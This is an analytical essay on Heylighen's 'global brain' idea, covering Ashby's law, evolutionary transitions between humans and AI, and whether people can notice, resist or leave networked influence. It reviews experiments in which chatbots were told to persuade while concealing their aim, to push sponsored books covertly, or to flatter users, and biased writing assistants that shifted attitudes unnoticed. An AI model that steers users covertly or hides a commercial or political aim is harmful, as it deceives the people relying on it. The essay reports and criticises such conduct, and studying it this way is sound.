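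A network could therefore need people to use different methods and still shape what they want. In many sales departments, managers let salespeople talk to customers in their own way, because no single way works on everyone. The managers care only that all the salespeople badly want the commission. Heylighen's mobilization systems could likewise leave people's methods free while shaping what they want, since these systems coordinate people's varied efforts towards "a given objective" that may come from somebody else.

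A network can also be varied without giving each person a varied life. If 100 villagers all know the same ten trades, each can switch between them, but the village has only ten trades. If each villager instead spends her life on one trade that nobody else knows, the village has 100 trades even though each villager knows only one.

| | Trades in the village | Trades each villager can practise |
|---|---|---|
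| Everybody knows the same ten | 10 | 10 |
| Everybody specialises in a different one | 100 | 1 |

By Ashby's measure, the village of specialists copes far better with surprises. Its members may also be freer, if they chose their trades and could train for others, which is the freedom Heylighen has in mind. But assigning the trades at birth would satisfy Ashby's law just as well.

Shann Turnbull, who studies how organisations govern themselves, drew nearly the opposite lesson from Ashby at the 2001 workshop in Brussels. In his abstract, published by the Global Brain Group, he worried that people are inconsistent, make mistakes and behave contrarily. He thought designers could reduce this unreliability as far as they liked by connecting people "like synapses", with requisite variety in decisions, communication and control. He also wanted to use people's contrariness to create checks and balances,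 and his model was the worker cooperatives of Mondragon in Spain, so he was not advocating obedience. Still, his abstract shows that someone can accept Ashby's law and take it as advice on managing people.

Heylighen's argument is stronger if people's wants are hard to separate from their methods. Someone who records the moths in her garden every night for pleasure may be the first to notice a new pest. If the network had persuaded her to take up a more popular hobby, it would have missed that warning. Since the network can't predict which odd interests will turn out to matter, it has a reason to leave many of them alone.

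The network would have a similar reason to protect people's judgement. If it relied on an engineer's opinion of a bridge, it would lose by making her careless about bridges. But it might lose nothing if she were careless about advertisements, and whoever sells the advertisements would gain. So the need for good judgement protects people mainly in the parts of life where the network uses their judgement.

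The benefits of independence also tend to arrive late. Suppose an obedient firm earns £110 million in a normal year and £20 million in a bad one, when something happens that its routines don't cover. A firm with more independent staff earns £100 million in a normal year, because people argue and try things that fail, but £80 million in a bad one.

| Bad years in a decade | Obedient firm (£ million) | Independent firm (£ million) |
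|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,010 | 980 |
| 2 | 920 | 960 |
| 3 | 830 | 940 |

In this example, the independent firm does better only if unexpected events happen about twice in ten years or more. Even then, an investor who compared the two firms in a normal year would prefer the obedient one. A network that learns from short-term results would make the same mistake, and could gradually remove the independence it will need later.

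Heylighen's argument also depends on the variety coming from people. If software could supply enough different responses by itself, Ashby's law would not imply that the network gains from its human members' independence.

### What happens to the parts of a whole

Some of Heylighen's colleagues expected a global brain to reduce people's freedom. Paulo Garrido thought that an organism must limit the freedom of its parts. In the message that Goertzel quotes, he imagines people who have no problems of survival or comfort but no reason to live. These people might never complain, so a network that measured its success by complaints or ratings would not detect the problem.

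Gottfried Mayer-Kress described a global brain that would detect and suppress violations of its rules. Its underlying condition was that no local pattern may grow at the expense of the shared one. Goertzel took him to mean that a global brain almost amounts to a decrease in human individualism. No larger body restrains a cell that lives alone in a pond, but a cell in an animal has to work within the animal's limits. People in a global brain would be in a similar position to the animal's cell.

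Mayer-Kress's condition is hard to reconcile with the example of the ants. A new trail begins as a local pattern that takes ants away from the shared one, and a colony that suppressed every such pattern would lose its explorers. The two views are compatible only if the rules cover a few things, such as pollution or which side of the road people drive on, and leave the rest alone. Heylighen himself accepts some suppression. In *The Global Superorganism*, he describes the police, the courts and the army as society's immune system, which deals with "internal renegades" such as criminals and terrorists. Ashby's law can't be used to decide who counts as a renegade. Inventors and fraudsters both depart from common practice, and it may take years to tell them apart.

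In his abstract for the Global Brain Group's workshop, Bruce Edmonds, a researcher at Manchester Metropolitan University, wrote that being part of a brain is a different experience from belonging to a community. He compared two ways a group can evolve. If its members evolve as separate units, they can adapt to one another and do better for themselves, while the group as a whole does slightly worse. Evolving as a single unit somewhat sacrifices the members' fitness (their success in surviving and reproducing) to that of the group.

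Edmonds thought the internet as a whole could not become a global brain, though parts of it might. He reasoned that evolution needs a population of things that copy themselves, vary and compete, and there is only one internet. His argument assumes that an intelligent whole can only come from evolution, not from design, which is debatable.

Heylighen still faces a serious difficulty. Even if a global brain with free members would work better than one with obedient members, as Heylighen claims, that alone does not make it likely to leave people free. If thousands of global brains competed, those with free members would tend to win. But a single global brain has no rivals, so something else would have to make it do what is good for it, such as a designer who agreed with Heylighen or a learning process that accounted for effects far enough in the future. Parts of the network, such as companies,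 do compete, but this will favor companies that leave their users free only where that is profitable, and will favor other companies elsewhere.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) reviews cases in biology where groups became individuals. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed the first animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies in which most members do not breed. Paul Rainey, of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, writes that in every known case the parts progressively lost autonomy. He considers the origin of complex cells particularly instructive. Two microbes formed an association, and one gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. It has lost most of its genes, and the nucleus now controls it.

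If society follows this pattern, Garrido and Edmonds are closer to the truth than Heylighen. But the comparison is loose, because nearly all of an animal's cells carry the same genes, so a skin cell that dies for the body helps copies of its own genes to survive. People do not have this reason to sacrifice themselves for eight billion others. Heylighen compares society to a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can live together or alone, and he describes humans, unlike social insects, as genetically ambivalent towards social systems. This ambivalence may protect people better than Ashby's law, because it doesn't depend on what is good for the network.

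### Orders and information in an insect colony

Even in a beehive, control can come from the workers rather than the queen, because bee genetics can give workers a reason to police one another. Male bees hatch from unfertilised eggs, so a worker who lays eggs can produce only sons. A male gets all his genes from his mother, while a worker gets half of hers from the queen and half from her father.

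The queen's sons carry on average a quarter of any given worker's genes. The son of a full sister, who has the same father as the worker, carries three-eighths, and the son of a half-sister carries one-eighth. If the queen has mated equally with $n$ males, the average over all the other workers' sons in a large colony is

$$\frac{1}{n} \times \frac{3}{8} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) \times \frac{1}{8} = \frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{4n}$$

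If all the workers have the same father, a worker's relatedness to her sisters' sons is 0.375, compared with 0.25 to the queen's sons, so she passes on more of her genes by letting her sisters breed. With ten fathers, her relatedness to her sisters' sons falls to 0.15, and she does better to destroy the other workers' eggs and leave the queen's alone. The two values are equal when there are two fathers. With more than two, evolution can favour workers who enforce the queen's monopoly on breeding without any compulsion from her, because this passes on more of their own genes.

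People could also do a network's policing. If a platform lowers the ranking of a whole group of sellers when one of them breaks a rule, the others have a reason to report her, whatever they think of the rule. Mayer-Kress's detection and suppression would then need no central police force, and the people doing it would be acting freely in their own interest.

Suppose an insect queen's scent stops workers laying eggs. The scent might disable their ovaries against their interests, or it might signal that a healthy queen is present and that they will pass on more of their genes by raising her young. An observer would see the same thing in both cases, but the two arrangements would develop differently over time.

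If the scent works against the workers' interests, any worker whose genes let her resist it will leave more descendants. Suppose such genes spread 5 per cent faster per generation than their rivals, and that one worker in 1,000 has them at the start. The resistant workers will make up half the population after about

$$\frac{\ln 999}{\ln 1.05} \approx 142$$

generations. The queens' descendants then need a stronger scent or a new one, and the contest begins again. If the scent is accurate information, workers who ignore it do worse, so nothing drives resistance and the arrangement can last. Manipulation tends to be unstable when its victims can evolve, whereas honest signals can persist because both sides benefit.

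Even the cells of a well-integrated animal can evolve to escape its control. Rainey describes rare transmissible cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, in which tumour cells have become independent lineages that pass from one animal to another.

By this reasoning, if a global brain manipulated people, they would slowly evolve or learn to resist it, and honest advice would eventually win out. This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons.

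A signal can be worth following even if it is often misleading. Suppose a network's good advice is worth £2 to a person each time and its self-serving advice costs her £5. If a share $x$ of the advice is self-serving, she breaks even when

$$2(1 - x) = 5x$$

which gives $x = 2/7$, or about 29 per cent. So long as she can't tell the two kinds apart, a network could mislead her more than one time in four before she would do better to ignore it altogether. The same sum holds for the insect workers, whose queen could exaggerate her health a little without losing their cooperation. Usefulness sets a limit to manipulation without preventing it.

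The other reason is speed. At 25 years a generation, 142 human generations take about 3,500 years, and software companies will change their systems long before then. People have to resist by learning, which is much faster. Rainey notes that ideas and practices can spread between any members of a population, while genes pass only from parents to children. But he also points out that AI systems change without reproducing, since developers retrain them and keep whatever improvements the systems have acquired.

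Suppose people take 60 days to see through a trick. If a network takes 90 days to find a new one, some trick is working for 60 days out of every 90. If it takes 30 days, the network always has a trick that works. As long as it replaces its tricks faster than people see through them, it doesn't need to understand people better than they understand themselves. A service with 10 million users could show 1,000 different messages to 10,000 people each and find out within days which ones work, while each user learns from only the one message they see.

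People also have some advantages. They warn one another, so if the first victim took 60 days to recognise a trick, her friends may recognise it in an afternoon. One insight can also protect someone against many similar tricks, as when she learns to distrust every offer that expires at midnight. But losing some weaknesses would also do people harm. A person who stopped responding to praise would be immune to flattery but would learn less from honest encouragement. People also can't learn from losses they never discover, such as when a traveller's assistant sends her to a slightly worse hotel without her noticing. We should therefore expect people to become resistant to crude and common tricks, but much less resistant to tricks that are rare, personal or cause only small losses.

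### Humans and AI as one individual

Rainey and Hochberg (2025) consider a closer union than Heylighen's in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* They ask whether people and AI systems could come to depend on each other so heavily that natural selection would act on them as a single unit, as it acts on the complex cell rather than on the microbes that once formed it. According to heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?*, they point to influences already visible, such as the effect of AI systems on people's choice of partners.

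Before chatbots became popular, Rainey (2023) argued in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that humans were very unlikely to come to live like social insects, but that a union with AI was easy to imagine. The main requirement is that children inherit the pairing. For example, society might give every child an AI device carrying algorithms copied from the parents' devices. Without such a rule, AI can still change the conditions in which people live and reproduce, but there are no family lines of human–AI pairs for selection to act on.

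Selection of this kind would be indifferent to manipulation. Suppose one assistant leaves its owners to have two children per couple, while another plays on their fear of loneliness until they have three. If couples share an assistant and their children inherit it and marry users of the same kind, the second group grows by half in each generation relative to the first. After ten generations, the ratio between them has increased by a factor of

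$$1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

The second assistant could spread without anyone having designed it to. But this evolution would take about 250 years, and it would stop if people changed assistants or regulators banned the practice. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's account of the 2025 article, emphasises that the outcome depends on how societies govern AI.

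If human–AI individuals did evolve, Rainey sees no guarantee that people would be in charge of them. Selection would favour whichever arrangement worked best, regardless of which partner created the other. People might end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Heylighen expects the opposite. Rainey's scenario is more speculative, since it requires a kind of inheritance that does not yet exist.

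In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a reply published in September 2026, Shi accepts the evolutionary question but separates it from a question about minds. Natural selection can act on a group that has no shared thoughts, and two thinkers can work closely together without becoming a unit of selection. Shi distinguishes five levels of integration, from AI as a simple tool to a union in which person and machine jointly maintain and revise memories of events. He says using AI to organise information is common today, but the full union is "not established". He observes that a driver may be helpless without her navigation system, yet it can still be external to her mind. Dependence alone therefore doesn't make a manipulated person part of the manipulator.

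In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt finds it unclear how people and self-copying AI systems could become subject to such evolutionary selection, and proposes organisations that replicate as a way for it to start.

Rainey discusses a similar possibility for businesses, which could happen much faster than in human families. Companies already vary and compete, but they don't normally reproduce. If a company stored its routines, training and decision-making methods in an AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new site and recruit new people around it. The most profitable copies would be copied the most. Rainey thinks such companies would probably select, train and keep people according to how well they complied with the system.

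Suppose a company like this has 100 employees, 20 of whom often overrule the software. Each year it dismisses half of those who do and hires replacements, one in five of whom do the same. The number who often overrule the software falls to 12 after one year, about seven after two and about four after three. The company has made its workforce more obedient by replacing people, without persuading or deceiving anybody. By Ashby's law, it is also less able to cope with a fault that is new to its software.

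## Whether people could notice the influence, refuse it or leave

An employee can overrule her company's software only if she notices that it is wrong, and if the company dismisses her for overruling it, she can look for work elsewhere. People inside a global brain might find it harder to notice errors and to leave. Heylighen and Goertzel argued about this in their 2011 interview for H+ Magazine, after Goertzel asked whether people who joined such a network would lose their freedom.

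Heylighen answered that people would get as much freedom as they wanted. When they wanted somebody else to decide, the network would give them one clear recommendation. When they wanted to explore, it would offer an unlimited list of options, with the ones they would probably like best at the top. The order would unconsciously influence people who stopped reading early, but he thought this would happen only because they didn't want to make the effort to notice it.

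Goertzel replied that effort isn't enough, because nobody has the time or mental capacity to examine everything that influences them. That is already true without a global brain, but he suspected that a mature network's influence would be more coherent and more intentional than that of today's fairly chaotic surroundings. People might be less free yet feel just as free as before, because people are good at making up stories about their own freedom.

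Heylighen thought Goertzel had overestimated the chaos. Within one culture, people drive on the same side of the road, eat with forks and take a smile as a sign of goodwill, almost without thinking. He estimated that about 99.9 per cent of our beliefs, concepts and attitudes come from other people. Cultural norms rarely come with reasons, he argued, whereas a global brain should record the information behind each recommendation, so that people can examine the reasoning and reject it. He conceded that a faster network might leave them less time to do this.

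Goertzel then noted that he and Heylighen had grown up before the network was prominent, and said that a society dominated by it might produce fewer people who question things. Such a society might give more freedom to the few who want it while making nearly everyone else stop wanting it. He also pointed out that Google doesn't explain its rankings, because doing so would reveal its formulas. Heylighen agreed that commercial secrecy was a major obstacle.

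### Which steps hold

Goertzel is right that attention is limited, but people can do a lot with a little of it. Someone who gets 50 recommendations a day and needs three minutes to check each one would spend two and a half hours on checking. If she checks only one a day, chosen at random, and one recommendation in ten is misleading, the chance that she catches at least one within 30 days is

$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$$

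Spot checks work only if a single check can reveal the fault. Somebody has to compare thousands of recommendations to see that an assistant favours hotels that pay its owner, and the owner holds the data.

His distinction between chaotic and coherent influence also holds, at least for strength. If 100 small influences each push a person's opinion one unit up or down at random, they mostly cancel, and the opinion typically moves about $\sqrt{100} = 10$ units. If they all push the same way, it moves 100 units, even though each push is no stronger.

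Heylighen's reply about culture shows that coherent influence is not new, but it is a poor defence of the network because he also says that culture strongly limits our freedom. Culture's influence may also be easier to notice than a personalised network's. A traveller who sees people eating with chopsticks learns that forks are only a convention. When software gives everyone different advice, a person would have to keep looking at other people's screens to learn that her own advice could have been different.

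Heylighen's best argument is the promise of explicit reasons. Goertzel thought that few people would make good use of an explanation of Google's results, and that most of those would be marketers trying to raise their own pages. But a few competent testers can warn everybody else, as they do with unsafe car seats, so the small number matters less than he implies. The marketers are a real problem, because they give a company an honest reason for secrecy as well as any dishonest one. Independent auditors who could inspect the formula without publishing it would solve much of this problem. Goertzel preferred a broader remedy from David Brin's book *The Transparent Society*, "sousveillance", in which ordinary people can watch the companies and governments that watch them. Heylighen called it a step in a good direction but admitted that he hadn't thought it through.

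The hardest question for Heylighen is who will grow up willing to object. If the network can change how much freedom a person wants, then giving her that amount does little to show that she isn't being manipulated. This is a preference shift like those in the simulated news feeds, except that it affects the preference for thinking independently. Neither man had evidence that it would happen, and Goertzel himself had doubts. He noted that the internet had also helped eccentrics find one another, such as people who converse in Lojban, a language built on formal logic. Heylighen said that he had questioned every assumption since his teens and had little fear of becoming an unwitting slave. That may well be true of him, but most people don't habitually question their assumptions.

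Sirois's 2020 Philosophy Now essay, *The Singularity of the Human Hive Mind*, goes much further than Goertzel. He thinks we would have to reject the connection altogether to remain individuals, and that if rebellion were possible, we probably wouldn't know it. No evidence could count against that second claim, because he can attribute any lack of evidence to the hive. Small experiments are more useful because researchers control the influence and can ask people whether they noticed it.

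### What a label changes

The simplest way to help people notice the influence is to tell them that an AI wrote the message. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Although 92 per cent of the readers who saw a label believed it, the AI label did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. Calling the model an "expert" may have made it seem more credible, and the researchers ran the study in 2024, when people knew less about AI.

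Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a plain AI label in live conversations. In July 2026 they had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and not to disclose that goal. The bot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label could hardly have made a difference, because 98 to 99 per cent of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Nearly 30 per cent of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

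A third group saw the same label together with the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. The shift in this group was 6.3 points, about half as large. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, yet they chatted slightly longer than people who had seen no notice. So it helps people to know what a system is trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices, and that a campaign could lie in them. They therefore want the notices to be binding and open to audit.

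Shoppers seem harder to protect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose an e-book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so a person who chose blindly would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
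|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with orders to push sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with orders to push them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People who noticed bias named the books they thought were being promoted, and their detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, and most people noticed none. When the chatbot promoted books openly but without labels, only 22 per cent reported any bias, though those who did were usually right about which books it favoured.

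The labels and warning lowered the chatbot's success by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. It is unclear why disclosure halved the effect in one experiment and barely reduced it in the other. The "Sponsored" label may have had less effect because it gives readers no reason to doubt the book, whereas learning that a chatbot was told to hide its aim gives them reason to distrust everything it tells them. The stakes may also matter, since choosing the wrong free novel does little harm.

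The last row of the table shows that concealment made the manipulation less effective. The chatbot that concealed its purpose sold far fewer sponsored books than the one that didn't, but it still sold many more than a search engine, and hardly anybody noticed the influence.

After the experiment, Salvi and colleagues told everyone which books were sponsored and asked again whether they wanted to keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. In the three groups whose chatbot had pushed books, the share keeping theirs fell by only about five percentage points. The chatbot may have found them books they liked, or people may tend to stand by a choice they have made, in which case telling them afterwards comes too late to change their minds.

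Warnings do little to stop a biased writing assistant from influencing the people who use it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public questions while software offered one-sided suggestions for completing their sentences. It reports that their attitudes moved towards the software's position, and that most of them noticed neither the bias nor the change. The suggestions influenced people more when offered as they wrote than when presented as plain text to read. Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped", even though the team had warned people both before and after the task.

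In *Reactive Writers* (2026), writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas that an opinionated assistant showed them. Although the study was not designed to prove cause and effect, it suggests a gap in Heylighen's picture of advice that people can take or leave. Someone can weigh every suggestion sensibly and still end up where the assistant was leading, because she never thought of the alternatives.

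Flattery may work even on people who have read a warning about it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels explaining how a flattering AI behaves and how that affects people changed how users saw the AI, but did not make them less susceptible to its advice about their personal lives. One explanation the paper offers is that a warning addresses people's reasoning, while flattery works by making them feel understood.

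Labels work better on pictures than on written arguments. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts containing misleading AI-generated images. Every label they tried made people believe the posts less, by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations on average. This is probably because a picture of an event is evidence only if the event happened, whereas an argument can be good whoever wrote it. But labeling an image only as AI-generated had little effect on whether people intended to share the post.

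Some earlier studies seem to contradict the results on text. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive if they thought an AI had written them. Gallegos and colleagues resolve much of this apparent contradiction by pointing out that people's ratings of a political message don't reliably predict how much it changes their minds, so people can rate an argument lower because they think an AI wrote it and still be persuaded just as much.

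### Learning whom to trust

People can also protect themselves by learning from experience which sources are reliable. In *BrainNet*, Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2018) found that people can do this even when the information goes straight into their brains.

Five groups of three people played a game like Tetris. One member, the receiver, had to decide whether to turn a falling block but couldn't see the gap it had to fill, while the other two, the senders, could see it. Each sender answered by looking at one of two lights that flickered at different rates, and electrodes on the scalp detected which one. A magnetic pulse to the back of the receiver's head then produced a flash in the receiver's vision for "turn it" and no flash for "leave it". The senders saw the result of the receiver's first decision and could send a correction while the block was still falling. The groups succeeded in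 81.25 per cent of trials, or 13 out of 16.

In each group the software picked one sender at random and sent the wrong answer on that sender's behalf in 10 of the 16 trials. The receivers had only the signals to go by, but over the session their decisions increasingly followed the other sender.

Sirois evidently has this experiment in mind when he writes about technology that might lead to a single consciousness, but the link worked more like a telegraph. Each sender passed on one yes or no at a time. The receiver saw it as a flash, knew what it meant and made up her own mind, so a direct link between brains doesn't have to bypass anyone's judgement.

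The unreliable sender was also noisy and had no plan. If the last trial had been worth a hundred times as much as the others, a dishonest sender could have answered the first 15 correctly and lied on the last, and the receiver would have believed the lie because she had learned to trust him. Checking an adviser's record therefore protects people much better from incompetent advisers than from patient, dishonest ones. The receivers could also compare two senders, but that would not help if the same company controlled both. Jiang and colleagues suggest studying malicious senders in later experiments.

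### The cost of leaving alone

People who distrust the network could leave it, according to the FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web. Heylighen compares them to hermits, or to people who refuse to own a telephone, and sees no reason why the network shouldn't tolerate them if they don't endanger anyone inside. He doubts that many would leave, because he expects the benefits of belonging to be very hard to resist.

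People may also stay in a network that they wish didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American college students to put a price on TikTok and Instagram, in experiments with money at stake. According to their 2026 summary of the work, *Product market traps in social media*, more than 1,000 students took part, and TikTok's users would pay $55 on average for four weeks of access. But the same users would pay $24 on average to switch it off for four weeks for everyone on their campus, themselves included.

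We can put the two answers on one scale by giving the value zero to a campus where nobody has TikTok.

| Situation | Value to the average user |
|---|---|
| Nobody on campus has TikTok | $0 |
| Everybody who uses it now has it, including her | −$24 |
| Everybody who uses it now has it, except her | −$79 |

The last figure, −$79, combines the $24 with the $55 she would pay not to be the only one without it. These are averages of answers to different questions, so the scale is rough, but it explains why she stays. Leaving alone would take her from −$24 to −$79, and she gains only if the others leave too.

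When students were asked why they used something they wanted everyone to lose, they most often mentioned the fear of missing out. They also valued access to TikTok less, at $39, if fewer people on campus used it. These results concern a four-week break and come from students, who share a small social world. Older people with scattered friends might answer differently.

Heylighen is probably right that few people would stay outside the network, but that wouldn't show that they benefit from it, because nearly everyone would also join a network that made life without it miserable. He also assures readers that the network would cease to exist if people stopped using it, but people who would all like to stop may keep using it because each is waiting for the others. They would also have no other network to join. According to the FAQ, rival networks are unlikely because a less successful bloc would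 have to open up to a more successful one, as happened in the Cold War.

None of this has to involve manipulation. If a student's friends arrange everything on one app, she will miss things without it, and she has good reason to join. But a company can make that loss bigger, which is closer to coercion than to manipulation. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can increase demand by making it worse not to use its product, for example with features that divide people who have accounts from people who don't.

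*A Necessary Evil* (2026), an interview study of teenagers and social media settings, takes its title from a participant's description of Instagram. The teenager didn't trust the company much but thought it was better than its competitors, and so felt there was no real option. When people are deleting an account, Instagram shows them screens that suggest downloading their data or trying an alternative first. Another participant took these screens as guidance, although they come from a company that is about to lose a user. We can't tell from interviews like these how common either attitude is.

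### Refusing by law

A law can solve the problem of being the only one to leave, because it applies to everyone at once. Two European Union laws directly concern manipulation by a network.

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act forbids companies to sell or use certain manipulative AI systems. The ban applies only if a system uses subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques whose objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also cause people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

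The words "or the effect" mean that the distortion need not be intended. Under the Act's preamble, a company need not have intended the harm either. The word "purposefully" makes it less clear whether the technique itself can be unintended. For example, a recommender system might learn in training to polarise its readers because polarised readers click more. Its makers could argue that no one had that purpose. A regulator could answer that the system kept the technique because it worked, and that this counts as purpose.

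The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. It would cover a chatbot that talked a lonely man out of his savings, but not an app that cost a driver four minutes or gave a traveller a slightly worse hotel. A court would not call either loss significant, even if the same thing happened to ten million other people and made someone a lot of money.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. That kind of notice made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They suggest borrowing from the EU's regulation on political advertising, which doesn't apply to chatbots. It requires advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to choose their audience, to explain how.

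The Digital Services Act comes closest to Heylighen's idea that people should get as much freedom as they want. It requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict what someone is like or will do.

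This gives people a real but narrow way to refuse personalised ranking. A feed without profiling can still put the most popular or most infuriating posts first, as long as it does so for everybody. People who switch after years of personalised ranking will also still follow the accounts it led them to, as the X users studied by Gauthier and colleagues apparently did.

Enforcement was still at an early stage in late 2026. The ban on manipulation had applied since February 2025, and since August 2025 authorities had been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To fine a company under the ban, they have to show what people would have decided without the system, which even researchers with control groups find difficult. The duty to disclose chatbots took effect only on 2 August 2026.

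In December 2025, the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, ordering X to pay €120 million. The case concerned X's paid blue ticks, its records of advertisements and researchers' access to its data, but did not cover how X ranks posts in its feed.

Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram switched users who had chosen the feed without profiling back to the personalised one when they closed the app or moved to another part of it. Users who wanted to refuse profiling had to do so again nearly every time they opened the app. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easier for Dutch users to find and to keep it on once they had chosen it. The ruling was provisional because it came in summary proceedings.
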